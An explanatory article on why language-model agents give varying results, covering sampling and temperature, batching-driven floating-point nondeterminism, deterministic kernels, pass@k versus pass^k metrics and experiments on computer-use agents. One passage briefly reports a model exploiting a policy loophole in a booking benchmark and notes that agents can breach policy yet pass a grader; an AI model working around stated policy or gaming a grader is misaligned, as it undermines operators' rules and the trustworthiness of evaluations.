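# Stochastic uncertainty in AI systems: what can be removed, what cannot, and how the rest is governed

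## What does it mean to call an AI system's behaviour stochastic?

An AI system built on a language model can respond differently to the same request. A chatbot asked the same question twice usually gives much the same answer in different words. The variation matters more when the system also takes actions, because one customer may then get a refund for a late parcel while another with an identical complaint is refused. Engineers call such behaviour stochastic, which means that it follows a probability distribution over outcomes instead of producing a single fixed outcome. A deterministic system gives exactly the same output whenever every input and condition is the same.

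### From scores to a choice

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far (the context), the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. Each step has a finite number of options, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of twenty tokens.

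Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary, work the calculation through for a customer-support system with four possible next moves. (A real system would spell out each move in several tokens; the tutorial treats each as one.) The model gives "look up the order" a score of 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask a clarifying question" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

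$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the system's operator can usually adjust. At $T = 1$, the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities in the middle column below.

| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
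| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same throughout the table. Temperature changes only how much likelier the higher-scoring options are than the lower-scoring ones. Looking up the order is the most likely action at every setting, but as the temperature rises, the chance of an outright denial grows from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen.

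The decoder chooses a token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and uses no random numbers. Setting the temperature to zero would make the formula divide by zero, so most software treats that setting as greedy decoding. Sampling draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose range contains it. At a temperature of 1, numbers below 0.637 select "look up the order", numbers from there up to 0.839 select "escalate the case", and so on, so a draw of 0.70 escalates the case. At a temperature of 0.5, the same draw would look up the order, because that option's range now extends to 0.869.

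### From a token to an action

An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The software around the model reads its output as an instruction, such as to query a database or issue a credit, carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next round. A run is one complete execution of a task, and the trajectory is the run's sequence of outputs, actions and observations. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), Anthropic's guide to testing, uses the word "trial" for a run and distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

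Drawing a different token may only change a phrase in a chat, but in an agent's loop it can change which tool the software calls. The tool call then returns a different result, and every later choice starts from a different context. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that filters customer records by the status "active" in one run and by "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries look almost alike but return different customers.

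The running example is an agent that decides refunds for an online shop. It takes 20 steps for each request and handles 10,000 requests a month (the numbers are invented). That makes 200,000 steps a month, each with at least one point where the trajectory could have gone another way.

### Stochastic, unrepeatable and unpredictable

These three words mean different things, but people often use them interchangeably, which causes a good part of the confusion about AI uncertainty.

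A stochastic process can be perfectly repeatable. The random numbers in a decoder usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that computes them from a starting value called the seed. NIST, the US standards institute, calls a process pseudorandom when its outcome is deterministic but effectively random to anyone who cannot see its inner workings. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this repeatability with two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each copy gets the same prompt and its own generator with the same seed, and at each step it samples from the fifty most probable tokens. Under matched conditions, the two copies produce the same forty tokens.

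Reproducing an AI system's output requires resetting its random number generator as well as repeating the prompt. Each draw advances the generator, so without a reset, the system uses a different random number when it receives the same prompt again. This is why ordinary users see variation that an engineer with full control of the machine could reproduce.

A process can also be deterministic and still surprise the person who uses it. NIST defines a deterministic algorithm as one that, "given the same inputs, always produces the same outputs", so a user who has seen the output for an input can predict it the next time, but the definition doesn't help them predict it the first time. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe a model that was asked how a surgeon was related to a boy. The text plainly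 identified the surgeon as the boy's father, but the model answered that she was his mother. They attribute the mistake to the many versions of an old riddle on the web in which "mother" is the right answer. That explanation doesn't require a random draw, so greedy decoding might well give the same wrong answer every time, and a user who had never tried the question would be just as surprised.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. NIST notes that the output of a cryptographic generator is unpredictable to someone who lacks the seed, but anyone who holds the seed can compute it. In one of several views of randomness, the philosopher Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, treats randomness itself as a special case of unpredictability, so it depends on what somebody is in a position to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats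 happening "unpredictably" and happening "by chance" as distinct notions. A related distinction separates aleatoric uncertainty (chance in the process) from epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge).

The word "stochastic" is also ambiguous. Hydari and Iqbal use it mainly for the random draw that can make the result differ when a system is run again. Stadelmann and colleagues use it for what a model learns. Training fits a function to a finite and noisy set of examples, so the function returns what is statistically plausible and will be wrong for some inputs. An image classifier of this kind may always give the same picture the same label and still mislabel 5% of pictures. That probability is measured across pictures, whereas the probability of a sampled answer is measured across repeated runs. The refund agent has both kinds of uncertainty, and rerunning a request reveals only the variation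 between runs.

### Failure rates, variance and independence

A failure rate is the share of runs, under stated conditions, that end in a defined failure. Failure is harder to define than it looks. For customer-service agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, policy breaches, incomplete transactions and misread requests. An automatic test has to reduce these to something a program can check. In *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), one language model plays a customer, and the agent under test has a set of tools and a written policy on matters such as returns and refunds. A run succeeds if the shop's database ends in the one correct state and the replies contain the required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could breach the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. A test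 can also mark a good run as a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in a successor to *τ-bench* because it had found a loophole in the policy that left the user better off.

Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of its 10,000 monthly requests. The shop should expect 100 failures a month. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, the variance of the monthly count is $np(1-p) = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 99$. The standard deviation, its square root, is about 10, so most months will have between 80 and 120 failures, a range a manager could plan staffing around.

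If failures are not independent, the same 1% failure rate can hide large differences between months. Most failures might come from an occasional bad update to the policy text, which makes the agent mishandle every request of a certain type until someone notices. Many months would then have almost no failures and a few would have hundreds, even though the long-run average could still be 1%.

The chance of an error across several outputs also depends on whether the errors are independent. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that errs on 5% of images and needs up to 30 images for one large item. They compute the chance of at least one error in 30 images as $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 78.5%. This calculation is correct only if errors on different images are independent. If poor lighting caused errors on either all 30 images of an item or none, the error rate per item would stay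 at 5%.

Variance affects test scores as well. A single run of a task either succeeds or fails, so it gives a poor estimate of the probability of success. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on one benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points, which could come from this variation alone.

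### At least once, or every time

A shop cannot tell from an average success rate whether the agent treats the same request the same way each time. It can find out by comparing two measures over repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs. Its pass^3 is $0.75^3$, about 42%, and its pass@3 is $1 - 0.25^3$, about 98%. The two measures are equal for a single run, and the gap between them widens as k grows.

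The right measure depends on the job. A programmer who can test five candidate fixes and keep the one that works cares about pass@5. A shop that handles refund requests should look at pass^5, because each customer gets one run and five customers with the same complaint can reasonably expect the same decision.

For a set of tasks, both measures are averages over the tasks. If a tester runs each task $n$ times and $c$ of those runs succeed, Yao and colleagues estimate them as

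$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes; the second is the share that contain only failures. Because the averaging comes last, nobody can work out pass^k from the overall success rate. In the 2024 results of Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. Had every task carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The model must have handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely. (GPT-4o is long superseded, and *SEATauBench* (2026), a Southeast Asian extension of the test, uses a later release with corrected retail and airline tasks. The arithmetic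 still makes the point.)

Newer models show the same gap. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 analytical tasks in one category and reports a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312. That is 26 tasks solved at least once and 15 solved every time, so success on 11 tasks depended on the run. In another category of 18 tasks, both figures were zero because no attempt succeeded.

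### Two claims

Writers on AI risk commonly make two claims about uncertainty. The first is that it cannot be eliminated. Stadelmann and colleagues review the available techniques, including combining several models, scoring the model's confidence and keeping people in the loop. They conclude that these "cannot eliminate the fundamental issue" that models can fail confidently in unexpected ways. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a risk management framework that NIST is now revising, warns that trying to remove negative risk entirely can be counterproductive "because not all incidents and failures can be eliminated".

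The second claim is that an organisation can govern uncertainty by measuring it, reducing it and limiting its consequences. NIST treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how much harm it would do, so an organisation can work on either. It then decides, within the law, how much of the remaining risk, called residual risk, to accept. But under NIST's framework, if the risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should stop until someone can manage it, so governing the refund agent may include switching it off.

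The first claim is too coarse to be simply true or false. NIST states it as a premise, and the argument of Stadelmann and colleagues concerns mistakes that come from learning, not from the draw at each token. The refund agent has several sources of uncertainty. One is the draw, which greedy decoding removes and a seed makes repeatable. Another is small numerical differences in the machines that serve the model. The order database may also change between runs, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot prevent this. Finally, the model may have a refund rule wrong, and can then make the same mistake in every run. An engineer could remove the draw completely without correcting the rule, so the claim has to be tested for each source separately.

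## Why does the same request give different results, and can that be stopped?

An engineer who wants the refund agent to repeat itself exactly has to find every point where two runs can differ. Hydari and Iqbal sort these points into layers, from the choice of a token outward to the world in which the agent acts. The table follows their layers and assumes the shop rents its model from a provider instead of running it on its own machines.

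| Layer | What varies | What would fix it | Who can fix it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding | The pseudo-random draw behind each token | Greedy decoding, or the same seed with the generator reset | The shop, if the provider offers the setting |
| Numerical computation and serving | The last digits of the scores; sometimes the model version or the hardware | Arithmetic that ignores other customers' requests, on a frozen model and machine | The provider |
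| Constructed context | The text that the software assembles for the model, such as policy passages, earlier messages and the list of tools | Saving the assembled text and replaying it | The agent's developer |
| Parsing and retries | How the software reads the model's output, and what it does after an error or a timeout | Fixed versions of the parser and its rules, and control over timing | The developer, in part |
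| Tools and environment | What databases, websites and people send back | Snapshots and recorded results | The developer in a test, nobody in live use |

The draw is the easiest of these to remove, although greedy decoding can make the text repetitive. The same draw is at work in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. People sometimes imagine that such a model explores random paths inside the network, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that a standard network applies the same layers in the same order every time. The chain of reasoning varies because the decoder samples the tokens in it. (A provider may add a search over several chains, but that is separate software around the model.)

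Even with the temperature at zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request, although only arithmetic remains and it should give the same result each time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Language models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The computer rounds after every addition, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains this with a format that keeps three significant digits. Suppose a computer uses that format to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, rounds it to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds the exact total, 1,008, to 1,010.

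With more numbers, more totals are possible. The lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different results. Rounding is also coarser in language models than in most scientific computing. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps less than three decimal digits of precision, and every score comes from very long sums.

This explains why a different order gives a different score, but not why the order changes when somebody repeats a request. The common explanation is timing. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, has many cores working at once, and they might add their partial results in whatever order they finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to this kind of scheduling. Thinking Machines Lab argues that timing is not the cause.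 It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit every time. A GPU can add results in the order they finish, but the computation that turns a context into scores typically doesn't do this.

Other people's requests change the order of the additions. A server processes waiting requests together in a batch, because this makes better use of the chip. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can add one sum from beginning to end. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. In the three-digit example, a single core working from the left would get 1,000. If one core held the 1,000 and another added the two 4s, the combined total would be 1,010.

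So the server is deterministic only for a whole set of requests, and a customer supplies one of them without knowing the others. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team behind the open-source serving program SGLang, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text alone twice as a control before running it in a batch. The chosen tokens were always the same in both solo runs, and only batching changed any.

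A difference in the last digits usually has no effect on greedy decoding because the leading token is well ahead, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 62 of a small model's 32,640 token choices, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05, so the leading token was at most about 5% more likely than the second.

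A rate of 0.19% sounds negligible, but a single change is enough to send the text elsewhere, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. If each token carried that chance independently, an answer of 500 tokens would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one change. (Near-ties probably cluster, so this is only a rough guide.)

### How much the output changes

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on the large model Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to what it calls batch-invariant kernels,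 whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, so that experiment shows a difference in wording, not in quality. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME'24 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem also varied, with a standard deviation that averaged about 9,200 tokens.

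The nine-point standard deviation on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the effect on the accuracy of today's largest models could be quite different. Answer length varied by around 200 tokens or less in the ordinary models, but their contrast with the reasoning models is partly an artefact, because Yuan and colleagues capped the ordinary models' answers at 2,048 tokens and allowed the reasoning models 32,768. The finding that most answers changed seems solid. On MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed somewhere between set-ups.

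Batching affects sampled output as well. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other prompts and recorded the token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, whereas those in between varied noticeably. The softmax formula accounts for this. If a token has probability $p$ and its score changes by a small amount $\delta$, the probability changes by about

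$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

At $p = 0.5$ that is $0.25\,\delta$, and at $p = 0.99$ only about $0.01\,\delta$. The refund agent may therefore not repeat a sampled run even with a fixed seed. At a temperature of 1, a draw of 0.636 selects "look up the order", whose range ends at 0.637. If batching lowered the probability of that action by 0.002, the same draw would escalate the case.

The studies disagree about which batch sizes cause the most variation. Fu and colleagues saw more with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. These results probably differ because each kernel library has its own rules for dividing the work. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model was perfectly stable at every batch size they tried when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens,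 batches of 8 and 16 affected the calculations behind more than half of the token choices, though they usually didn't change the token chosen. Testing only 512-token texts would therefore make the system look deterministic when it isn't.

### What identical output costs

The direct remedy is to add the numbers in the same order for every batch. Three operations in a typical language model involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from different positions in the text). For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab divided the work the same way at all sizes, which made it about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention was harder because long texts need splitting to run at a reasonable speed. The usual method fixes the number of pieces, so four cores would share 1,000 positions as 250 each. The lab instead fixed the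 size of the pieces, giving three of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries no longer depend on how busy the chip is.

To measure how much determinism slows the server, the lab had a smaller model produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard server took 26 seconds and the deterministic one took 55. A better attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard server. The lab had not tried hard to optimise the code, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that the SGLang team later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

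Another approach is to check the output only where necessary. LLM-42, a system that Hatta describes, generates text with the fast kernels, checks the tokens against a deterministic computation and rolls back to the last token that matched if they disagree. Requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check, so the overhead grows roughly with the share of requests that do. A related system, MarginGate, checks only the near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it made the output of an 8-billion-parameter model repeatable while checking 18.6% of the token choices.

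Calculating with more digits also helps. Yuan and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic reduced the share of MATH500 answers that diverged from over 90% to 2.2%, but it roughly doubled memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Their own method, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. This needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in 32 bits and call it a valid way to get determinism. The 2.2% of answers that still diverged in Yuan and colleagues' tests suggests more caution, at least for long answers on different hardware. Extra precision makes near-ties flip much less often, but the sums still depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

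All of these methods leave the model alone and change how the computer runs it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried training the model to have fewer near-ties. Their method, margin regularisation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ whenever the two highest scores, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$, are closer together than a margin $m$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\bigr).$$

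The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The value of $m$ was set to twice the level that 99.9% of the measured changes in score from batching stayed below, because batching might lower the leader's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time.

On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning to 38.1% with the penalty, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less (by 1.3 points for the smallest) but prevented fewer changes. The remaining changes happened at gaps as wide as before, since training doesn't change the hardware's rounding, and the penalty did not help on programming tasks. The trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the trade-off might be better in larger ones. For now, the penalty is a poor choice for anyone who needs exact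 repeatability, because it lowers accuracy and more than a third of the answers still change.

Model developers have another reason to want identical arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and then learns from the scores its attempts receive. Usually one program generates the attempts and another does the training, and small numerical differences between the programs make the model being trained slightly different from the one that made the attempts. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment, training collapsed partway through when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training remained stable when the two programs produced exactly the same numbers, but a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

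### An engineering problem, with conditions

Hatta concludes from the work on batch-invariant kernels that bit-exact reproducibility of large models is a tractable engineering problem and not a fundamental limit. The evidence supports this view for the numerical layer. A model with 235 billion parameters gave a thousand identical answers, which would be unlikely if large models were random by nature. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty add that the operation whose result varied with the batch on Nvidia chips gave bit-identical results on Apple's, so the variation comes from how programmers wrote the kernels. This kind of uncertainty can therefore be eliminated, and whether to do so is a choice about speed and cost.

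The result holds only for one model on one kind of machine with one version of the software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software release may return a different value. Hatta's larger aim is to make the whole process of building a model repeatable, including training, but Hatta accepts that it would be unreasonable to demand this for a trillion-parameter model at 2026 prices.

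Hardware can also fail at random. A faulty chip may return a wrong value without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. No choice of seed or kernel prevents this. Deterministic software makes such faults easier to catch, because two healthy machines of the same kind should then produce bit-for-bit identical results, so a mismatch means something is broken.

### What a customer of a hosted model cannot control

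A company can choose the chips, install batch-invariant kernels and refuse all updates only if it runs its own copy of a model. If it rents the model, it doesn't see the batches, and the provider may move its requests to different hardware or replace the model. Hydari and Iqbal warn that the load from other requests can also interact with routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks.

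Customers may not even be able to control decoding. Some providers accept a seed but promise only to try to reproduce results, because the systems behind the service can change. Some also fix the temperature of their reasoning models, so a customer can't switch to greedy decoding. A customer could offer to pay extra for a deterministic service, but if the provider doesn't sell one, that customer can't remove the numerical variation, even if it could be removed in a laboratory.

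The shop's own developer is responsible for the next two layers. Before each call to the model, the agent's software assembles a context from the customer's message, the order history and any policy passages a search returns. If somebody edits the policy overnight, or the software inserts the current date, the same message produces a different input the next day. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend logging the complete context. An engineer can then rerun the model on exactly the same input, and if the output still differs, the cause must be the decoding or the arithmetic.

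Parsing is ordinary software, so it usually extracts the same action when given the same output and the same rules. But timing can change what the software does next. If the order database takes too long to respond, the software may retry the query, pass the case to a person or carry on without the information. What it does can depend on how busy the network is at the time, so a developer only partly controls this layer, even with every version fixed.

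### What no seed can fix

Hydari and Iqbal write the result that an agent gets back from an action as

$$O = \mathcal{E}(A;\, E),$$

where $A$ is the action, $E$ is the state of the environment at that moment and $\mathcal{E}$ stands for the outside system that carries out the action. Everything described so far can at best make $A$ the same in two runs. $E$ lies outside the model and outside the agent's software, and a seed has no effect on it.

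In a test, the developer can hold $E$ fixed by running the agent against a copy of the database or by playing back recorded results. This is worth doing because otherwise a second run does not repeat the same experiment. In live use, holding $E$ fixed would defeat the purpose of the agent. If a courier delivers the late parcel at noon, the refund agent should find that out at one o'clock rather than receive the morning's answer again.

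Other people are part of the environment too. When the agent asks whether a box was damaged, one customer may send a photograph, another may reply two days later, and a third may have forgotten what the box contained. The agent's own actions also change the conditions for the next run. If it issues a refund, a second run of the same request starts from an order that has already been refunded. Even with the right seed, the saved context and batch-invariant kernels, an engineer would have to reverse the payment before trying again.

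## Does a deterministic system fail less often?

Suppose the shop runs its own copy of the model with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels. If the refund agent has the wrong rule for orders that arrive in several parcels, it will still fail whenever a customer writes in about such an order.

### Why a deterministic program has a failure rate

Long before language models, software engineers used probabilities to describe the reliability of deterministic programs. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, report that newcomers often ask why, since software doesn't wear out. If a program fails once on a particular input in a particular state, it will fail on that input in that state until somebody fixes it, and engineers call such failures systematic. Littlewood and Strigini answer that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, whereas users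 care about when failures happen, which depends on the inputs that arrive. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, adds that nobody knows which inputs would make the program fail (otherwise the developers would fix the faults) or which inputs users will present.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the argument to language models. Let $f(x)$ be a deterministic system's response to request $x$, let $O$ be 1 if that response is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and let $P(x)$ be how often the request occurs in use. Then

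$$\text{failure probability} = \sum_x P(x)\,O(x, f(x)).$$

A deterministic system either always fails on a given request or never does, so its failure probability comes entirely from $P(x)$. If the refund agent mishandles every split delivery and nothing else, it fails on 1% of requests at a shop where split deliveries make up 1% of them. At a furniture shop where they make up 8%, the same program fails on 8%. If requests arrive independently, the number of failures at the furniture shop has the same distribution as it would for an agent that fails at random on 8% of requests.

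A deterministic program may also treat similar inputs very differently. In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) argue that statistics can apply to deterministic software. They describe a program that repeatedly applies a short formula to a number, then checks whether the result is below 0.5. The formula is chaotic, so a tiny change in the starting number can eventually change the result completely, and in practice nobody can predict the answer.

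Language models can be sensitive to wording in a comparable way. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That maximum doesn't measure how often real users hit on a bad format. But a deterministic refund agent might approve "my parcel came late" every time and refuse "the parcel was late" every time, and the shop would still be uncertain which of the two a customer would write.

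### When greedy decoding helps and when it hurts

Greedy decoding can raise or lower the failure rate, depending on how often the model's most probable action is the right one. If each request is a single choice between a right and a wrong action, a sampling agent fails with a probability equal to that of the wrong action. On the same request, a greedy agent always fails if the wrong action is more probable and never fails otherwise.

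Suppose the agent gives the right action a probability of 0.9 on 95% of requests and 0.3 on the rest. Sampling then fails on 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 13% of requests, and greedy decoding fails on 5%. If the probability is instead 0.99 on 80% of requests and 0.4 on the other 20%, sampling fails on 12.8% and greedy decoding on 20%.

Greedy decoding also makes failures cluster. Suppose a courier strike brings in 300 complaints that the agent treats as identical. A sampling agent that wrongly refuses 5% of them will refuse about 15 customers, while a greedy agent will refuse all 300 or none. Refusing all 300 does more harm, although a manager would probably notice it sooner.

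### An experiment with computer-use agents

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tested whether determinism makes agents more reliable. A computer-use agent looks at screenshots of a desktop and responds with mouse clicks and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark that covers office software, web browsing and system settings. Agent S3, a program that runs such an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). On roughly 42% of the tasks, then, some runs succeeded and others failed.

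Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used batch-invariant inference to remove the randomness from three open models. In a further condition, the model also wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and the agent followed that plan in every run. Each cell below gives the share of runs that succeeded (pass^1), then the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded (pass^3).

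| Model | Sampling | Deterministic | Deterministic with a fixed plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.329 / 0.222 | 0.293 / 0.166 | 0.313 / 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.226 / 0.125 | 0.259 / 0.180 | 0.262 / 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.253 / 0.152 | 0.290 / 0.205 | 0.264 / 0.169 |

With deterministic decoding, Qwen reliably solved a net 20 fewer tasks, while OpenCUA solved 20 more and UI-TARS 19 more. All three changes were statistically significant. Each model's average success rate moved in the same direction as its pass^3, as one would expect if greedy decoding changes the answers as well as making them steadier.

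The gap between the two figures in the deterministic column is more surprising. Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of runs but solved only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. If the agent and the desktop were both deterministic, every run of a task would have the same result and the two figures would be equal, so something differed between runs. The most likely cause is the desktop, where a window may open slightly later or a web page may have changed, giving the model a different screenshot.

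The fixed plan undid most of Qwen's loss and most of UI-TARS's gain. The model wrote the plan before trying anything, so a bad plan would spoil every run. Some models did better with plans based on earlier attempts, which the researchers had labelled as successes or failures. After two rounds of such planning, pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.651 for GPT-5 and from 0.382 to 0.424 for Kimi K2.5, but fell from 0.673 to 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

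The other experiments used these three stronger models with ordinary sampling. In one, the researchers changed cosmetic features of the desktop, such as the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position or time zone. In another, they rewrote the instructions to spell out what the automatic grader would check. They also let the agent retry up to five times after a failure, with either a bare failure message or a simulated user's feedback about what was wrong. The table gives pass^3.

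| Model | Original | Cosmetic changes | Clarified instructions | Retries, no explanation | Retries with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.416 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.557 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.382 | 0.496 | 0.634 |

Only Claude's drop after the cosmetic changes was statistically significant. Clarified instructions helped GPT-5 more than determinism helped any of the open models, and some of the original instructions were ambiguous. For example, one task asked for a note on a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the grader required speaker notes.

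Some of the improvement came from easier tasks and better agreement with the grader, as well as from removing ambiguity. GPT-5 wrote the clarifications with access to the grading script, which an ordinary user doesn't have, and the researchers corrected 25 of the 361 by hand. One original task asked for five addresses in Shenzhen, but the faulty grader accepted exactly three. The clarified version asked for three, and the agent went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three. Another clarification supplied the web address of a researcher's profile that the agent previously had to find.

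The experiments also cannot show how much unreliability comes from randomness and how much from ambiguity. When an instruction has two readings, a sampling agent may follow one in some runs and the other in the rest, so the ambiguity shows up as variation between runs. A greedy agent in an unchanging environment would follow the same reading every time and would either always pass or always fail. Measuring how the two causes interact would require testing the same models with and without sampling, on both the original and the clarified instructions.

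Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that removing randomness leaves an agent less able to adapt to small changes in its surroundings. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They ran only sampling agents, not the deterministic ones, on the altered desktops.

### What repeatability is good for

Determinism is useful even if it doesn't lower the failure rate. If the refund agent pays the same customer twice, for example, an engineer will want to reproduce the faulty run. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled run is also repeatable when the seed and all other conditions are the same, so this doesn't require greedy decoding.

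A replay shows what the agent did, but the engineer needs many runs with different seeds to learn how likely that behavior was. Many runs are also needed to check a repair. If the engineer corrects the policy text and the case then succeeds once with the old seed, that is weak evidence that the correction works, because the new text changes the probabilities and the old random numbers may now select different tokens.

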